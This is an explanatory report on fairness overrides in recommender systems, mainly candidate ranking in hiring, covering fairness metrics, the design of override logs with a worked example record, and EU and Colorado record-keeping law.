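# Fairness overrides in recommender systems: recording human corrections and feeding them back into training data and rules

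## What is a fairness override in a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that scores and ranks items or people and shows a short list to a user or a decision-maker. Shops use recommenders to pick products, video platforms to pick clips, and recruiters to decide which of several hundred applicants to read first. The *slate* is the ranked list that appears on the screen. Many organisations give someone, here called the *reviewer*, the authority to change, flag or reverse the system's recommendations. A *fairness override* is a reviewer's change to a recommendation because the original seemed unfair.

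A correction is a fairness override only if the person makes it because they think the ranking is unfair. A recruiter who moves an applicant up because the applicant lives near the office makes the same clicks as one who thinks the ranking is unfair, so the software cannot distinguish the two cases unless someone records the reason.

For example, a job platform might rank 200 applicants for a post and show the employer the top ten. Applicant A is tenth, with a score of 2.0. Applicant B is fourteenth, with a score of 1.4, so the employer doesn't see B. A reviewer with access to the full ranking sees that B's record looks much like A's apart from a career break, and suspects that the model gives lower scores to people with such breaks. The reviewer puts B in A's place, so the employer no longer sees A, even though the reviewer had no objection to A.

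### How a slate comes about

Most recommenders work as a series of filters. In the version that Google teaches to developers, candidate generation first narrows a huge collection, such as YouTube's billions of videos, to hundreds or thousands. A second model scores these candidates and selects about ten. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the scored list before anyone sees it, for instance by removing items that the user has disliked or moving fresher ones up. Google lists fairness among the uses of re-ranking.

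Large companies add stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce team, describes a system that retrieves thousands of candidates from a billion-scale catalogue, narrows them to hundreds with a lightweight pre-ranking step, and ranks those using richer data, all within a few hundred milliseconds. The team now runs all three stages inside one neural network. OneRec, a competing design, generates recommendations with a single model instead of stages, so a reviewer has fewer intermediate lists to inspect.

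The stage at which an error enters limits who can correct it, because a re-ranker can only order the candidates it receives. In the experiments of *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender passed on its 30 best items, which included the item the user later chose for only 11.9 to 23.4% of users. For the rest, no reordering could have put that item first. A reviewer who can open the full ranking can still find B in fourteenth place, but B would not be there to reinstate if an earlier filter had removed B before scoring. Some platforms log the candidates they discard. RecFlow, a dataset from the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou that *UniRec* (2026) uses, contains the candidates removed at each stage over 37 days.

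Engineers train the scoring model on logged behaviour. Each past recommendation becomes a training example, and its *label*, the value the model learns to predict, comes from what somebody did next, such as clicking, buying, applying or replying. The choice of label matters, and Google's *Scoring* warns that a badly chosen objective can favour click-bait or overly long videos. It also warns that an item's position on the page distorts the data.

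Labels in hiring are less complete. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a candidate recommender at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which learned from the replies of people whom recruiters had contacted. During the 27-month study, 14.86% of contacted candidates replied positively, 13.67% replied negatively, and the rest did not reply. Jobindex does not know who got the job. A candidate whom nobody contacts sends no reply, so the system's outputs affect the data engineers later use to train it, which is known as a *feedback loop*.

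### To whom fairness may be owed

A recommender gives information to the people who read its list of recommendations and exposure to the people or items on that list. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates user fairness from item fairness. Research it reviews found that women and older people received less accurate film and music recommendations, which is unfair to users. It also found that minority items received less exposure, which harms whoever made or sells them. The two aims can conflict, since a list that gives unknown sellers more room may suit the shopper less well.

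Recommender systems often involve more than two parties. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairness in Recommender Systems* that on a music service, listeners, artists, record labels and the platform may want different things. A platform that maximises listening time may mostly promote artists who are already popular.

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) gives the fullest account of what the parties in hiring want. It draws on interviews with 40 people around the Jobindex recommender: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five companies. Recruiters use the system, which ranks job seekers. Companies are affected by the recruiters' choices, and the agency has its own interests.

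When asked what fairness meant, most interviewees talked about individuals, saying that anyone with the qualifications should have the same chance. When the researchers asked how they would judge a list of 20 recommended candidates, many instead wanted to compare the share of women, or of older people, on the list with the share in the pool of qualified candidates. A reviewer may well switch standards too, using one to compare A with B and another to look over all ten names.

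Several remarks bear directly on the example. Employees had dealt with client companies that preferred not to take on women who had small children or were of an age to take maternity leave. One job seeker thought some employers might want to give a chance to senior people trying to return to work. An employee said the second page of results could hold as many qualified people as the first, but the people on the second page would get no offer. One recruiter admitted losing concentration around the twentieth CV. The sample is small and comes from one Danish agency, so it shows which concerns exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

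### Four tests of fairness

*Group fairness* requires that some statistic be similar across groups. The usual choice is the selection rate:

P(shown | group g) = P(shown | group h)

The groups differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex, age or ethnicity on which the law restricts differential treatment. A stricter, conditional comparison counts only the qualified people in each group, and this version best matched what the Jobindex interviewees wanted. Analysts often report the ratio of the two rates. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard in detail.

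Suppose that 80 of the 200 applicants are women and that three of them are on the slate. The selection rates are 3/80 (3.75%) for women and 7/120 (5.83%) for men, a ratio of 0.64. If B is a woman and A a man, the reviewer's swap brings both rates to 5% and the ratio to 1, turning an apparent failure into parity. One swap can do this mainly because the slate is small. The original gap is weak evidence about the model, since its test statistic is about 0.66, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. If A and B are both women, the swap doesn't change either rate.

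*Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Wang and colleagues credit Dwork and co-authors with the first formal version, which caps how fast outcomes may change as people differ:

difference in outcome(A, B) ≤ L × distance(A, B)

Here L is a constant. The difficulty is deciding how to measure the distance between applicants. If a career break counts as a relevant difference, A and B are some way apart and the gap in their scores may be acceptable. If it doesn't count, they are close together and the gap looks like a violation. The reviewer and the model's designers could agree on every fact about the two applicants and still disagree about whether the break is relevant. A fixed cut-off after the tenth applicant makes the problem worse, because the tenth and eleventh get opposite outcomes however alike they are.

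*Fairness of exposure* ties visibility to merit:

exposure(A) / merit(A) = exposure(B) / merit(B)

Wang and colleagues call the general form calibrated fairness. If the model's scores are the measure of merit, B deserves 1.4/2.0, or 70%, of A's exposure, but B gets none on this slate. A platform that produced many similar slates could correct this by showing B seven times for every ten times it showed A. But the formula only works if the ratios between scores are meaningful. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the ranking, but it raises B's fair share to 80% of A's exposure. The formula also depends on the scores being a true measure of merit, which the reviewer disputes.

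*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person's outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

outcome(B) = outcome(B, had B belonged to group h)

Checking this takes more than changing "female" to "male" on the form, because sex may have influenced other things on the CV. If B took the break to raise children, B's male counterpart might never have taken one. To run the test, someone has to supply a causal model of such influences. A reviewer can more easily rescore B's own CV with the gap filled in. That shows whether the model penalises breaks, but not whether the penalty amounts to unequal treatment of women. Deldjoo and colleagues class that kind of question as indirect fairness, and their example is an institution that uses a candidate's location as a stand-in for race.

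### Five kinds of intervention

A reviewer who objects to B's rank can respond in several ways, and people often use "override" loosely to mean any of them.

| Intervention | In the example | What changes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Override of one recommendation | The reviewer puts B in tenth place, and A drops out | This slate |
| Audit flag | The reviewer reports that B's rank looks unfair | Nothing on the slate |
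| Counterexample | The reviewer documents A and B as similar people with scores of 2.0 and 1.4 | Nothing on the slate |
| Reversal on appeal | B complains, and the platform reinstates B | B's outcome |
| Change of a rule | The platform stops using career breaks in scores, or sends such cases to a person | Every later slate |

Unlike a flag, an override removes someone from the slate. The reviewer therefore makes two judgements, that B belongs among the ten and that A should be the one removed, but may have thought hard about only the first.

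A counterexample is evidence that a system has violated a stated standard, such as a policy that similar applicants should score alike. Without that policy, different scores for two similar applicants are odd but don't show a violation. Comparing B's CV with and without the gap would also work, so the case doesn't need two real people.

Appeals begin with the person affected, who has to know there was something to appeal. B never appeared on the slate and may not know that a ranking took place. So the cases that come from appeals will tend to differ from those reviewers find themselves.

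A rule change affects people whose cases no reviewer has examined. Such a rule is often a *guardrail*, which operates outside the learned model and either limits what the system may recommend or sends a case to a person. *FAIRGate* (2026) presents a recent variant for ordinary recommendation lists. For each list, a software agent chooses from fairness policies that people have defined in advance, and it may not invent its own criterion. The system checks the repaired list before delivering it. A reviewer who rescues B has more freedom than the agent, but the decision applies only to B.

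### Ranking people and ranking products

What an override can do depends partly on whether a recommender ranks people for jobs, loans or homes, or ranks products such as songs and shoes. Wang and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law covers employment, admissions and housing; it does not protect a film from a low rank. A shop can also make up for a product's poor placement today with better placement later, over millions of recommendation lists. A job vacancy closes once somebody has filled it, so a fair average over the year does not help a candidate who was ranked unfairly low for that job.

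The meaning of fairness is also less clear in entertainment. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most do not specify which moral claim they address. They saw little sign of public debate about whether niche films deserve more recommendations, while there is plainly such debate about fairness in job recommendation.

The line between recommending people and recommending products is blurred, since most products provide someone's livelihood. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, recount the criticism that shopping recommenders favour popular goods and make smaller sellers hard to find. The microlending platform Kiva falls in between. Its users browse loans much as they might browse products, but *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) points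 out that the loans the recommender shows them influence which borrowers get funded. Evidence about recruiters comparing CVs applies reasonably well to decisions about individual borrowers or tenants, but poorly to a shop, where correcting a single slate makes almost no difference to a seller and the useful intervention is usually a rule.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random profiles in its database. A score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend".

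Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. The researchers also tested each position separately, as US guidelines do. Among positions with enough data to test, 10.62% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.32% and 14.74%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, a difference that the average hides. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-recommended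 group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward in the affected positions.

These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, which is a good reason to have a person check the output too. The study also shows how little a single reviewer can correct. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, and a person was unlikely to look at those the model had rejected. This is called *selective review*, where reviewers see only some cases and the system partly determines which ones. In addition, 42 of the models served more than one company, so a recruiter who overrode an applicant's rejection at one company would not have changed the model or the applicant's score at the next.

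The study does not show that overrides would have helped. The researchers could not see how employers used the recommendations, and they had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The tool sorted applicants into two classes and did not show a ranked slate of ten, so its errors are similar but not identical to B's situation.

Kennedy and colleagues call research on human oversight of recommenders "growing but not yet mature". The 2026 Jobindex study by Kaya and Bogers is one of the first to compare a deployed candidate recommender with the people who use it. Across 58,765 jobs, they divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men. The ratio was 0.699 for the recommender's top picks and 0.791 for the candidates whom recruiters contacted from its list. It was 0.813 when recruiters searched by hand without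 using the list, and 0.854 when they looked at the list and then also searched by hand.

Human involvement was associated with more even results, but recruiters chose which lists to consult, often based on how hard a job seemed or which industry it was in, so the jobs being compared were not alike. The recruiters' choices were also not fairness overrides in the sense used here, because they were picking people to contact, and Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. The company did not retrain the model during those 27 months, so any corrections the recruiters made could not have changed its later recommendations.

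## What should the record of an override contain?

An *override log* is the stored record of overrides, flags and accepted recommendations, with enough context to interpret them. People usually read it weeks or months later. An engineer may want training examples, while an auditor may want to compare groups. Neither saw the reviewer replace A with B, so the log has to hold whatever they need to reconstruct that choice. Software can fill in most of the fields, but only the reviewer can supply the reason for the override.

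### What the system produced

The log should keep the whole slate and its scores as they stood before the reviewer changed anything. An entry that reads only "B promoted to tenth" leaves out A, who lost the place, so nobody could later compare the two. If the page displayed AI-written summaries of the applicants, the log should keep those too, since they affect what a reviewer notices. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* similarly advises employers using software that conducts interviews that they should be able to reconstruct what the AI highlighted and what the recruiter reviewed.

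The record should also include the candidates who did not appear. B was fourteenth, so the reviewer moved B past the applicants in eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth place, and one of them may have had a career break too. Without their data, an auditor can't question why the reviewer chose B over them. The auditor also needs data on all 200 applicants to calculate selection rates. Storing 200 rows per vacancy takes little space. A shop with a billion products can't record them all for every page view, but it can keep the items that reached the scoring model and a random sample of those that earlier filters removed.

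The record should identify the version of the model that gave B its score of 1.4 and the version of the re-ranking rules that then produced the slate. Without these, engineers may try to fix a fault that no longer exists, or blame the model for the effect of a rule. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes a log format that includes the model's identifier, the rule version and a hash of the configuration, a short code that changes whenever a setting does.

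In a recommender with several stages, these details may be spread across several logs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that share a decision, where no single log contains the whole decision. The remedy is simpler for a recommender because its stages run in a fixed order. Each stage can attach the same request number to its log entries.

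### What the reviewer did

The log should record the exact action, such as "replaced A with B in tenth place". The draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN (2026) published in August, has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A log that records only edits will miss cases where a recruiter disregards the slate and searches by hand.

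*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for people who work with AI agents, also includes a flag for whether the person refined the agent's decision or substituted a different one, because the two would otherwise leave identical records. On a slate, moving someone from ninth to eighth is a refinement, whereas bringing B in from fourteenth is a substitution because it changes who the employer sees.

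The record should also show whether the reviewer saw the system's scores before judging, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A reviewer who has seen the scores for two CVs may partly repeat them instead of giving an independent opinion. If the log doesn't show the order, an analyst who finds 95% agreement can't tell whether the system is good or the reviewers are deferring to it. A platform can ask for a quick judgement first, then reveal the scores, ask again and store both answers. This takes extra time, so it may be practical only for a sample of cases.

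Recording how long a reviewer spends on each decision helps to separate considered decisions from reflexive ones. A reviewer who accepts 40 slates in two minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each, so those acceptances are poor evidence that the slates are fair. A long interval is harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else.

The record should include the reviewer's role, so that later readers know what the person knew and was allowed to do. A recruiter may know the job well and have a target to meet, while a fairness specialist may know neither the job nor the employer. A stable code for each reviewer also lets analysts check whether one person accounts for most of the overrides. Some logging tools can't identify individual reviewers. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that spent about 32 person-hours setting up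 logs for its language-model workflows. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual overseer. Adding the overseer's identity would have required changes to the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

### How the case came up and how it ended

Each entry should include the probability that the case was selected for review, so that analysts can weight it later. If a platform sends reviewers every borderline slate and one in 50 of the rest, borderline slates will be overrepresented in the log, and an analyst who doesn't know the two rates will overestimate how often the whole system goes wrong. Appeals and chance discoveries have no known selection probability, so the right entry is "unknown", because a default of 1 would imply that every such case was reviewed.

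Someone has to add later whether the employer contacted B, interviewed B and made an offer. Without these outcomes, nobody can study what followed from the override. But they don't show whether the reviewer was right. If the employer rejects B because of the career break, the rejection will look like support for the model's low score. A has no outcome, and the log must not store that blank as a rejection.

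### Why accepted recommendations belong in the log

A log that contains only overrides can't distinguish a biased model from a review pool with more women in it, because it omits how many people of each gender were reviewed. Suppose that reviewers examine 600 women and 200 men in a month and override the system to raise 30 women and ten men. The override rate is 5% for both groups, but the overrides alone would make the model appear to underrate women three times as often as men.

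Such a log also has no evidence of agreement. The reviewers left 760 of those 800 recommendations alone, so an engineer who trains only on the other 40 has no record of where the model was right. But reviewers may leave a recommendation alone without agreeing with it, so the log should distinguish "checked and agreed" from "opened, no action" and "never opened". The reviewer who swapped A for B left the other nine applicants in place, but may not have thought all nine belonged there.

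### Five reasons behind the same click

The reviewer could have put B in tenth place for any of the following reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason code | What might have happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The software read B's eight years of experience as three | Correct the data and rescore B |
| Information the model lacked | B sent a strong portfolio that the model never received | Consider adding portfolios as an input |
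| Fairness judgement | The reviewer thinks the career break should not count | Test whether the model penalises breaks, then consider new labels or a rule |
| Company policy | The employer interviews every qualified applicant returning from leave | Write the policy as a guardrail |
| Personal preference | The reviewer and B went to the same university | Keep the entry out of training |

A single "override" field would give all five the same label, "B should rank above A". After a factual error, this label would be paired with the wrong input, and the model would learn that three years of experience can outweigh A's longer record. In the portfolio case, the model has no input for what impressed the reviewer, so it will give weight to some feature it does have, perhaps B's address. Training on a policy override gives the model a rough imitation of a rule that software could apply exactly, and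 the imitation will persist after the employer drops the policy. A model trained on the reviewer's preferences could come to favour one university.

*CHAP* treats an override as several signals. The corrected output can serve as supervised training data, while repeated overrides may reveal an unclear threshold or a missing rule. The reason code helps determine which use is appropriate.

The categories overlap. If B's application didn't explain the break, the model lacked information and may also have treated B unfairly. Reviewers should be able to choose a main and a secondary reason, or say they are unsure. Reviewers who choose a fairness code should also name the standard they think the system broke.

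Free text can record reasons that the codes miss. If 20 reviewers choose "other" and all mention career breaks, the company needs a code for them. The text can also show that a reviewer picked the wrong code. But it is slow to analyse, and people may write a tidier reason than the one they acted on.

### The record for A and B

Here is a full entry for the example, with invented details where the example had none.

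| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Vacancy 318; 200 applicants; 4 May, 10:12 |
| Slate before review | Ten applicants with scores; A tenth at 2.0 |
| Candidates not shown | 190 applicants with scores; eleventh 1.9, twelfth 1.7, thirteenth 1.5, B fourteenth 1.4 |
| Versions | Ranking model 3.2; rule set 18 |
| Selection for review | Random sample of slates; probability 0.05 |
| Order of judgement | After seeing ranks and scores |
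| Action | Replaced A with B in tenth place |
| Places left alone | First to ninth; opened, not individually checked |
| Reason code | Fairness judgement |
| Standard | Similar applicants should score alike |
| Free text | "Same experience as A apart from a 14-month break, irrelevant here. No objection to A. Did not compare eleventh to thirteenth." |
| Time spent | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Reviewer | R-07; fairness reviewer; may change slates but does not hire |
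| Outcome, added 3 June | B: interviewed, no offer. A: not shown, so no outcome |

An engineer could use this entry to rescore B under model 3.2 with the gap filled in. If the score rises to about 2.0, the reviewer was right to suspect the break. If it stays at 1.4, something else explains why A and B scored differently, and the reason code records a mistaken belief about the model. An auditor would notice that the reviewer never looked at the three applicants between A and B.

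### Published formats and draft standards

Published formats cover parts of this record. The one closest to hiring is an example for a staff-promotion system in the *12 records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. The record in that example includes the time of each action, the user, the candidates' profiles and scores, the assessors' notes, and each decision with its justification. A general list in the same guide adds the model's version and settings. Neither list includes the probability of review, or whether the assessor saw the score before forming a view.

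*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which presents a method for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, gives a shorter list of six mandatory log fields: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. A log could contain all six and still not explain B's promotion. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* objects to logs of this kind because many failures come from the way people and systems divide the work. It proposes recording when authority passes from one to the other, when a person checks the output, and who is responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring workflow, so we don't yet know whether busy recruiters would complete such a record.

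The draft standards are more general. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), from the European standards body CEN, is the European version of an international draft on AI logging. It gives a "user override event" as an example event type and allows people to create entries by hand. It also warns that systems which keep learning need safeguards against absorbing biased or erroneous data. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists the information to log as error details, how the system handled the error, and context such as timestamps and user IDs. That list does not include the reason for an override, but the draft imposes no fixed schema, so an organisation could add it. ISO lists the international text as being in the final steps of publication.

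CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a companion draft written for the AI Act, describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how a system was functioning. The purpose is to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An organisation could verify both without knowing why a reviewer preferred B. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the general point that a log can formally satisfy a recording duty and still fail to support human oversight.

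*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that public consultation on the companion draft ran until 20 August 2026. DIN gives 7 October as the closing date for the human oversight draft, which includes retrospective review and testing for automation bias. The texts may still change. Separate international guidance on oversight, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

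### Keeping protected attributes apart

The record for A and B has no field for sex, age or ethnicity. Reviewers and engineers rarely need these to handle a single case, and including them would make it easy to train a model on them by accident. But auditors do need them. The alerts in AESIA's promotion example are supposed to detect when candidates of one gender or ethnicity are promoted unusually often, so the software must be able to look those attributes up somewhere.

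One solution is to keep two stores. The override log identifies each applicant by a random code. A second store, under different control, links the codes to any protected attributes the applicants chose to disclose. For an audit, an authorised analyst joins the two in a restricted environment, exports only totals, such as the number of overrides per group, and then deletes the combined file. The system records each join. AESIA recommends recording who opened a record, when, from where and with what level of permission, and the same details would suit the joins.

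This arrangement reduces exposure but does not make the log anonymous, because someone still holds the link between codes and people. A reviewer can also defeat it through free text, since writing "maternity leave" puts B's sex into the log. Totals for very small groups can identify individuals, so the analyst should withhold them. The second store will lack data on applicants who choose not to disclose it, and most in the pymetrics data chose not to.

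Reviewers have privacy interests too. A log with timings and reviewer codes could easily be used to monitor staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which examines records of AI agents' work, warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions and private data to people who don't need them. It recommends limits on what the logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and a way to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute. The same limits would suit an override log, subject to any retention period the law sets.

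### Whether anyone reads it

The best evidence on who might use such a log comes from *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which reports 2022 interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 spent at most 10% of their time on fairness and more than half on building and validating models. They regarded system failures as emergencies, but not fairness problems, and most were neutral about having more time for fairness work.

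Every company had a fairness team, but it usually joined after the model was already live. Most interviewees could choose whether to follow its advice. One said engineers would normally just remove a feature if asked, but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. An override report that ends with "stop using this field" may therefore be more likely to lead to a change than one that says the model undervalues people returning to work.

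Engineers and fairness teams also had trouble understanding each other. Engineers ran into unfamiliar terms, and one complained of getting feedback on outdated designs. Another wanted to know why the fairness team thought part of a model might introduce bias. Half of the interviewees had difficulty reusing their companies' earlier fairness metrics because the code was kept without an explanation of its context. Interviewees found legal teams much easier to work with because those teams got involved early and gave clear answers.

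Several fields in the record for A and B address these complaints. The version numbers show whether a criticism applies to the current design, and the pair of applicants gives an engineer a concrete case to test. But Yan and colleagues did not study override logs, and they interviewed only technical staff, some recruited through their own contacts. Their findings apply most directly to large consumer platforms. A recruitment agency that buys its recommender from a supplier has a further problem, because the engineers who could act on the log work for another company.

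## What does the law require to be recorded, and how may the records be used?

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law both distinguish the company that builds a recommender (the "provider" in the EU and the "developer" in Colorado) from the company that uses it (the "deployer"), and require both to keep records. Neither law has a rule specifically for fairness overrides. A company's record-keeping duties depend mostly on what its system ranks. The strictest rules in both places cover software that ranks job applicants, but mostly don't cover software that ranks videos or shoes.

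### The EU AI Act

The Act lists recruitment software and credit scoring among its high-risk uses. It exempts some tools that perform only minor tasks, but never those that profile individuals, so a recommender that scores applicants doesn't qualify for the exemption. Six articles matter most for overrides.

| Article | Who must act | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Examine training data for bias and take steps to prevent it |
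| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Let the overseer disregard, override or reverse an output |
| 15 | Provider | Limit biased feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers with authority; keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

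These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the Act does not require an employer to keep logs from its candidate recommender, although data protection and equality law already apply.

Under Article 12, logs are for spotting risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping deployers check how it runs. The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match, so it prescribes none for hiring logs.

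Article 14 lets the reviewer put B back on the slate, but no article requires anyone to record the reason. The retention duties cover only logs that the system generates automatically. These would normally include the click that replaced A with B, but arguably not the typed explanation. The employer also has to keep the logs for only six months. The reviewer changed the slate for vacancy 318 on 4 May, so the employer could delete the log in early November, perhaps before anyone had enough cases to look for a pattern.

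Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after release. Many recommenders stay fixed for months until engineers retrain them on accumulated data, and it is unclear whether that counts as continuing to learn. Either way, Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A provider that trains the next version on override logs would have to check those logs for bias. If an employer retrains the system itself and changes it substantially, in a way the original assessment did not foresee, the Act treats the employer as the provider, with the same duties.

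### Reusing the log in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company can do with an override log. If a company collected B's data to fill one vacancy, it needs a legal basis to train a model on them. The training must also be compatible with the original purpose, unless B consents or a law permits the use. The company must delete personal data when it no longer needs them, so the AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't allow it to keep everything indefinitely.

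Reviewers should expect applicants to read their comments, because the comments are probably the applicants' personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, B could probably ask to see the note dismissing the career break as irrelevant, and A could ask to see the words "No objection to A".

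Testing for bias may require more sensitive data. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other characteristics, but not to data on sex or age. Article 10 of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the protected data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

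An employer that buys its recommender could use ethnicity data to test the overrides it has logged, but because of the ban on sharing, this permission would not let it send those data to the supplier whose model needs correcting. The employer could send the supplier the totals, or a counterexample without the sensitive field.

### Colorado and the score that someone has seen

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. It excludes advertising, marketing, "differentiated product recommendations", search and content moderation, so a shop or video platform ordinarily has no duties under it. The act does not qualify the word "search", so a supplier of candidate-search software might claim that exclusion. The claim would be hard to sustain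 for a tool that ranks named job applicants, since the act specifically mentions ranking as a way to influence a decision.

Colorado's main duties apply when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the act has no general exception for outputs that a person reviews. California's rules, which start on the same day, cover only tools that replace human judgement, as Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains. A tool falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reviews every slate carefully could therefore take the same software out of California's rules, but not necessarily out of Colorado's.

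The state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that determine what the employer must prove. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 presumes that an output influenced the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the first name on the list cannot.

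Hiding the scores from the manager would not be enough to avoid the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) notes that a tool may also have material influence by filtering or narrowing the information that people consider. The employer in the example sees ten of 200 names, and the software chose nearly all ten.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person who decided

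- analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had reasonably enough time to do so;
- had the authority and expertise for an independent review;
- reached a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The record for A and B contains some of this. It shows that reviewer R-07 spent six minutes and 40 seconds and departed from the ranking, but not which documents R-07 read. More importantly, the rules concern the person who made the hiring decision, and R-07 can change slates but does not hire. An employer that relied on R-07's swap would still need evidence of how its own manager chose among the ten.

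The act requires deployers to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years after a decision. Its examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documents about mitigation, and do not include overrides. Still, an employer who wants to rebut the presumption two years later will need a record of what its manager considered. Developers must also keep version identifiers, changelogs and update notices for three years, which should help an auditor establish which model gave B a score of 1.4.

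### Whether anyone can enforce it yet

The adopted rules were not yet final in early December 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists the remaining steps: the Attorney General issues a formal opinion, the department files the opinion and the rules with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

A federal court order also bars the Attorney General from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion to block it. The AI company xAI, which has challenged the act, has 28 days from the rules' adoption, or until 17 December, to file that motion. The order does not change the 1 January start date, so employers who wait for the court may have no records of the decisions they make in the meantime.

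Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation that the Attorney General considers fixable, though the Attorney General can deny them this time for knowing or repeated violations. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that such a statement does not bind the department and leaves the key terms undefined.

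Applicants can't sue under the act itself, but they can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and the court then divides fault between the developer and the deployer. The act also voids contract terms that make one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct. A supplier therefore has a financial reason to read its customers' override reports, which the engineers in Yan and colleagues' interviews mostly lacked.

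### Human review on request

Colorado's act requires employers to announce beforehand that they use software to rank applicants. Within 30 days of a decision against an applicant such as B, they must explain the software's role and how to request a human review or the correction of inaccurate data. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. B could have three years of experience corrected to eight, but could not demand that the employer change a score of 1.4 to 2.0.

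The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, such as B's CV, and must not default to the system's output. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer ten days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and do not allow AI to assist. If B asks on the day the explanation arrives, the answer could come 75 days after the rejection, and someone else may have the job by then.

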